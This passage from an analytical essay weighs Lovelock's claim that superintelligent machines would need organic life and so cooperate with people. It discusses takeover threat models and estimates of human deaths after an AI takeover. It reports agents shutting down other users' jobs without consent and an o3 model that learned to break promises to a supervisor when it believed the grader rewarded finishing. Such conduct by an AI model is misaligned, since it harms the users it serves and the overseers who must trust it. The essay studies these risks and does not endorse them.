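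To offset 1 per cent more sunlight, the mirrors would have to block about 1 per cent of it. The Earth presents a disc of 127.5 million square kilometres to the Sun, so the mirrors would need a total area of at least 1.3 million square kilometres, about the size of Peru. In practice they would have to be larger, because part of the shadow of distant mirrors misses the Earth.

The Sun brightens so slowly, however, that machines could offset the change by adding only about 11,500 square metres of shade a year, less than two football pitches, though replacing worn-out parts would take far more work. To offset their own waste heat, they would have to add shade much faster. If their energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, they would need the first 1.3 million square kilometres within 140 years and the same again 23 years later. Even if each of SpaceX's planned million satellites shaded 1,000 square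 metres, together they would cover 1,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of that first area.

Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be much easier. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world this way by about half a degree for a year or two. The particles soon fall out, so the machines would have to keep replacing them, and if they stopped, the heat would quickly return. The machines could also grind up silicate rock and spread it on the ground, which speeds up the same reaction that plants speed up. For the very long term, Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention moving the Earth to a wider orbit and removing matter from the Sun to keep it from brightening.

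Nobody has yet run any of these schemes at planetary scale. But none of them obviously depends on forests, and machines capable of filling the Earth with industry could probably carry out at least one.

### The biosphere as insurance

Even if machines could replace organic life, they might be unwise to get rid of it, because they have no second Earth on which to try this first. They could test a mirror a little at a time and tilt it away if something went wrong, but they could not easily bring back an extinct biosphere. A cautious machine would also want better evidence that a dead Earth would stay cool, since the best evidence so far comes from a model with an eighth of the real cloud cover and a weathering rate taken from a living planet.

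It would also struggle to work out which species it could do without. Crist's review mentions that fungi on tree roots affect how much carbon dioxide the trees absorb. Whales feed at depth and defecate at the surface, which fertilises the plankton that carry carbon down. Few people would have guessed that whales help to cool the planet this way, and there may be many more such links.

The argument can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that the substitute fails, q the chance that the biosphere would then prevent disaster, L what the machines would lose in the disaster and c the cost of keeping the biosphere. Keeping it is worthwhile if

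pqL > c

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10, the machines should keep the biosphere as long as doing so takes up less than one ten-thousandth of everything they stand to lose. For beings that expect to last millions of years, even that fraction could be a great deal. Forests and plankton are useful as a backup because they would fail for different reasons than a mirror would, whereas a second mirror might fail for the same reason as the first.

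This seems to be the best version of Lovelock's fourth premise, and it doesn't depend on the strong form of Gaia. Its weak point is q. If a shade that was holding back centuries of waste heat suddenly failed, the planet would start heating within years, too fast for any forest to respond. The biosphere is better insurance against slow mistakes, such as a gradual build-up of carbon dioxide. The machines would also give up more by keeping forests as their economy grew, since they could use the land for solar panels. As they learned more about the climate and built more backups, p would fall. Lovelock allows for this by putting a time limit on the need for organic life.

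### What people add

The reasons for keeping plants and microbes don't apply to people. Plants don't need intelligence to remove carbon dioxide, but Lovelock thought people contributed mainly intelligence, which the machines would have in abundance. He expected them to become "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us", as he wrote in the article drawn from the book. In a passage that Springer Nature Communities quotes, he also wrote that electronic life "alone can guide Gaia through the astronomical crises now imminent". If so, it is hard to see what is left for people to do.

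Crist objects that it is "not at all clear that humans are necessary to help Gaia control the climate", and wonders whether the cyborgs might keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. When BBC Science Focus asked Lovelock whether the new beings would need humans because humans are such an integral part of the system, he answered, "Exactly, yes." But humans can be deeply involved in the system without being useful to it, and so far their main effect on the Earth's temperature has been to raise it.

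Uncertainty about the climate doesn't give a machine the same reason to keep people as it does to keep whales. Nobody has seen the Earth's climate work without plankton in modern conditions, but it worked without humans until about 300,000 years ago. A machine wary of disturbing the climate would have more reason to worry about what eight billion people were doing to it than about how it would work without them.

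Lovelock could have made a better argument by treating human intelligence as a backup too. A solar storm or a software fault that disabled the machines might leave human brains unharmed, and people could then repair the mirrors or restart the power stations. That would give electronic life a reason to keep some humans alive, educated and equipped, though perhaps only a few thousand.

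## Would needing organic life make machines cooperate with people?

Suppose that Lovelock's first five premises are all true. His sixth is that the machines will then cooperate with people out of self-interest.

### Instrumental goals

Many researchers who fear advanced AI reason in a similar way. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because it will achieve little if someone switches it off or it runs out of energy. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove them faster with more computers, and it might take land and electricity from people to run them.

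Lovelock reasoned in the same way, but counted a living planet among the things any machine would need. The two arguments are compatible, since a machine that secures whatever it needs will secure the biosphere if that is one of its needs.

But machines could secure what they need from people without cooperating with them. People need wheat and cattle but don't negotiate with either. Plantation owners enslaved people because they needed their labour. If machines needed human help to regulate the climate, they would have a reason to keep people alive but also to control them, because free people might refuse to help.

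Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that machines would have another reason to be wary of people, who could build a second superintelligence that might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to the post, answered that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If Shulman is right, the machines could let people live under guard, which might be peaceful but would hardly be the collaboration Lovelock had in mind.

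Lovelock saw part of this problem. He wrote that without the "overwhelming presence of Gaia" the cyborgs "would in no time be our masters", and that negotiations between the two species were "almost impossible to imagine".

### Upkeep and substitutes

A machine that depends on a service has reason to keep the provider only while the service is worth more than the provider's upkeep and no substitute is a better bargain. Let v be the value of the service, u the upkeep, and s the value of the best substitute after its own costs, or zero if there is none. The machine keeps the provider if

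v − u > s

Upkeep includes whatever the machine gives up, such as land it could have covered with solar panels. Suppose people provide a service worth 10 and their upkeep is 4, which leaves 6. A less capable device provides a service worth only 8, but its upkeep is 1, which leaves 7. The machine would replace the people with the device, even though they do the job better and their service is worth more than their upkeep.

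Soares points out that something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, even though horses had not become any worse at pulling things. People keep most of the remaining horses because they like them.

Economists have a well-known reply to the fear that a stronger party will have no use for a weaker one. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, gives an example. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of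 them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

As Yudkowsky points out, this argument assumes that both countries will continue to exist whatever happens. It ignores the possibility that Freedonia would gain more by taking Sylvania's land. An owner could always find some work for a horse, but that work might be worth less than the horse's hay.

Lovelock's own comparison gives little reason to expect that needing organic life would make machines cooperate with people. He thought that people would be to cyborgs what plants are to people. People need plants, yet they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, and in 2020 scientists at Kew Gardens estimated that two in five plant species were at risk of extinction. Needing plants has led people to protect the most useful ones, often by growing a few crops on land that used to support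 many other species.

The comparison with Kew is no more reassuring. A botanical garden needs only a few specimens of each plant, so a cyborg collection of humans could preserve the species without keeping most of the eight billion people now alive. People also visit Kew for enjoyment, which doesn't depend on whether the plants cool London.

Pets are a better model in that owners keep them out of affection, which can last after a pet stops being useful. But Lovelock's argument rests on self-interest and doesn't show why machines would feel affection for people. Owners also control their pets' breeding, which has produced breeds as unlike wolves as pugs. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader wonders how people could trade fairly with dogs "without the dogs being defrauded of everything". Another replies that it is better to be a happy pet than dead.

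### How long the need would last

Lovelock wrote that the machines would need organic life "initially at least". In Powell's account for NBC News, the cyborgs might later replace plants with photovoltaic ones that generate electricity, and fruit trees with trees that bear batteries. Oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn from blue to brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he did not imagine that the cyborgs would grieve for humans. Springer Nature Communities quotes another passage, in which the planet's self-regulation "is no longer aimed at sustaining our form of biosphere alone".

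So Lovelock predicted that the cooperation would be temporary, and he was cheerful about it. A reviewer for The Times, quoted on the publisher's page for *Novacene*, had "never read a jauntier book about artificial intelligence taking over the world". But in his review for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers doubts that machines as powerful as Lovelock's would need the Earth in any recognisable form. He asks what would stop them from removing its inconveniently warm atmosphere or turning the planet into processors.

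It's unclear how long Lovelock expected the Novacene to last. According to Appleyard, he gave it about a century, because a world run by cyborgs would change so quickly. According to Powell, he thought it could last about a billion years, until the Sun became too hot. Appleyard also describes an unknowable age after the Novacene, whereas Lovelock told Powell that it would probably be the last era of life on Earth. He may have changed his mind between the two conversations.

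We can't tell from either figure how long the machines would need people, because that depends on when they have good enough substitutes. The peace could also fail before then. Suppose a machine gains 1 unit a year from human help and could gain 50 at once by seizing people's land, which would end the help. If it will need people for another century, it gains more by waiting, since the help will be worth 100 units. Once fewer than 50 years remain, it gains more by attacking, even though it still needs people. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first, while the machines still depended on them. The peace would be safer if neither side knew when the need would end.

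### Ten groups and one planet

The argument so far treats electronic life as a single agent, but Lovelock expected it to be a whole kingdom of life. Suppose ten groups of machines share the Earth, and each can use 3 units of its resources to cool the planet, which gives every group, including itself, a benefit worth 1 unit. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 units and gains 7 overall. But a group that contributes alone uses 3 units to receive 1, and a group that stops contributing while the other nine continue receives 9 units and uses none. Whatever the others do, each group is 2 units better off if it doesn't contribute.

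A smaller agreement might hold if four groups each promise to pay as long as the other three do. Each would spend 3 and receive 4. A group that pulled out would lose its gain of 1, because the other three would stop too. The remaining six would benefit from the cooling without paying, but the planet would get only four-tenths of the possible cooling.

The problem also shrinks if one group is large. If five of the ten merged, the new group would receive 5 for every 3 it spent, so it would contribute without any agreement. Lovelock's cooling therefore works best with one dominant machine, but such a machine would also have the least need to bargain with people.

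Humans all need a cool Earth, but that shared need has so far not been enough to make them stop heating it. Crist complains in *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, that Lovelock never considers whether people might cut their emissions in time. He was more hopeful about machines. People have occasionally done better, as when the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the ozone-destroying gases that Lovelock's detector had found around the world. Affordable substitutes and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty helped it succeed.

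Today's AI agents also struggle to share. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. They ran 77 scenarios across four settings, and the teams did worse in all four. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not.

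Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often did too much instead, shutting down or cutting back other users' jobs without consent between about four and seven times in each run. Opus 5 agents never did this. The runs with such interference usually had better overall results than those without it, which suggests that efficient machines will not necessarily be considerate.

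These agents were working for people and had no stake in their own survival, so we can't infer from the experiment what superintelligent machines would want. The results do suggest that being able to talk is not enough to make agents share well. The Claude teams improved at every size when Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct them, but Lovelock did not explain who would lead his cyborgs.

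Lovelock relied on the machines' self-interest rather than on rules. Bertolami (2026), in *The new Geological Age that never was*, proposes limiting how much of the world's energy AI-driven machines may use. He reads Lovelock as moderately optimistic provided that there is suitable regulation, which is a more cautious position than Lovelock's own.

### Would selection favour restraint?

Lovelock thought evolution would shape the cyborgs. "Overarching the whole thing is natural selection," he told Appleyard. He found this reassuring because older forms of life survived after mammals appeared. Plants did survive the arrival of mammals, but many large animals in Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived.

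Selection would make the ten groups' problem worse. Suppose nine contribute to cooling and one does not, and each group grows in proportion to what it has left. The contributors have 6 each left and the free rider has 9. The free rider's share of the machine population rises from 10 per cent to 14 per cent after one round and 20 per cent after two, and everyone gets less cooling as it spreads.

Daisyworld avoids this because a white daisy cools itself as well as the planet, so the trait that helps the planet also helps the daisy. A machine that spends its resources on a mirror in space cools its rivals just as much as itself. Selection could favour restraint if planets with reckless machines died out and planets with careful ones multiplied, but the machines would have only one Earth.

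Restraint could still spread if it accompanied a trait that selection favours. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats AI training as a form of selection. In a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of actions, an unrewarded trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. Companies now make more copies of the models that customers like, so traits that people value may spread. That pressure would weaken once machines built and chose their own successors.

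Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has explained Landry's ideas to a wider audience, think selection among machine parts would eventually kill everyone. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen distinguishes their argument from Omohundro's and Bostrom's, which concerned what a machine would do to reach its goals. Landry and Ellen focus on which machine parts survive and multiply, whatever the goals.

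The argument has three steps. First, no control system can correct all the effects that a vast population of machine parts has on its surroundings. Second, some of those effects help the parts producing them to survive or multiply, and so become more common. Third, the conditions that suit machines, such as extreme temperatures and little oxygen or water, are deadly to organic life. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

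The brown sky and falling oxygen that Lovelock describes are close to what Landry and Ellen predict, and he reached them by similar reasoning. But Landry and Ellen also claim that this outcome is inevitable, which is much harder to show. Machines that understood the pressure toward it could make rules against it, as people do against pollution. They could also keep the conditions they like in enclosed spaces, as chip factories already do, or in orbit. Landry and Ellen would answer that such precautions have to work forever. That is a fair worry, but some precautions could last a very long time, especially if the machines wanted them to.

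### Where the machines' goals come from

Whether machines would want such precautions depends on their goals. Lovelock tried to avoid this question by appealing to a need they would all share. But a cool Earth matters only to a machine that cares about the future, so one that wanted only to finish today's task would have no reason to protect the oceans.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* how training can shape what a model pursues. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run in which an automated grader scored the model's work and which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave each copy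 a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents implied the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they implied the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Training had strengthened a motive that the developers did not intend and that was unrelated to the model's physical needs.

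Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model might please its graders only to protect some other aim, and would then have no reason to continue once the graders no longer had power over it. Lovelock's cyborgs would be in a similar position with people. While they needed people, self-interested machines might behave just like machines that cared about people, so decades of peace would be poor evidence of how they would behave once they no longer needed people.

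Chivers argues that the outcome depends entirely on how people build AI and what they tell it to do, and that treating the Novacene as inevitable means giving up responsibility for it. The experiment with o3 supports his main point that how people build these systems matters, but it also suggests that telling a model what to do is not enough, since training can teach it something else.

According to The Economist, Lovelock considered work on autonomous weapons "as foolish as it is deadly". Bio Based Press' *Consequences of the Novacene* (2020) describes his warning about leaders who want to build such weapons but mostly don't understand them. He could consistently fear simple weapons in human hands and still trust superintelligent machines. But if electronic life might develop from military systems, it is odd to worry about what those systems learn to do and then assume that the machines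 that develop from them will be peaceful.

### What it would cost to spare people

Once the machines no longer need organic life, its survival depends on whether they would give up some resources to keep it alive. Yudkowsky thinks machines indifferent to people would not. The Earth intercepts about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light, so machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap for it. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

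Several readers objected that Arnault gives millions to charity. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so the size of his fortune explains very little about his giving. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply while machines depend on a living Earth, because they would have a selfish reason to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it. It applies once that dependence ends, and Lovelock expects the dependence only "initially".

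The best reply is that the machines would need to care about people only a little to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial growth by less than a month, and that they would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs which had seized power would have at least a slight motive to accept that loss, perhaps because training had left them with some concern for people.

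Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Soares's post that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving nature and on many other things most of them care about only a little. Soares doubts the comparison helps, because he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly.

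Slight concern for people might also protect very little. Greenblatt notes that machines could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. His rough guess is that if AIs seized power against their developers' wishes, about half of all people would die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects people to fight back and thinks that probably either relatively few would die or everyone would.

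Competition could give machines much more to lose by sparing people. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare people would hardly matter to machines as a whole, but it could make one of them lose a war with its rivals. Even machines that were fond of people might then sacrifice them for fear of losing to machines that were not.
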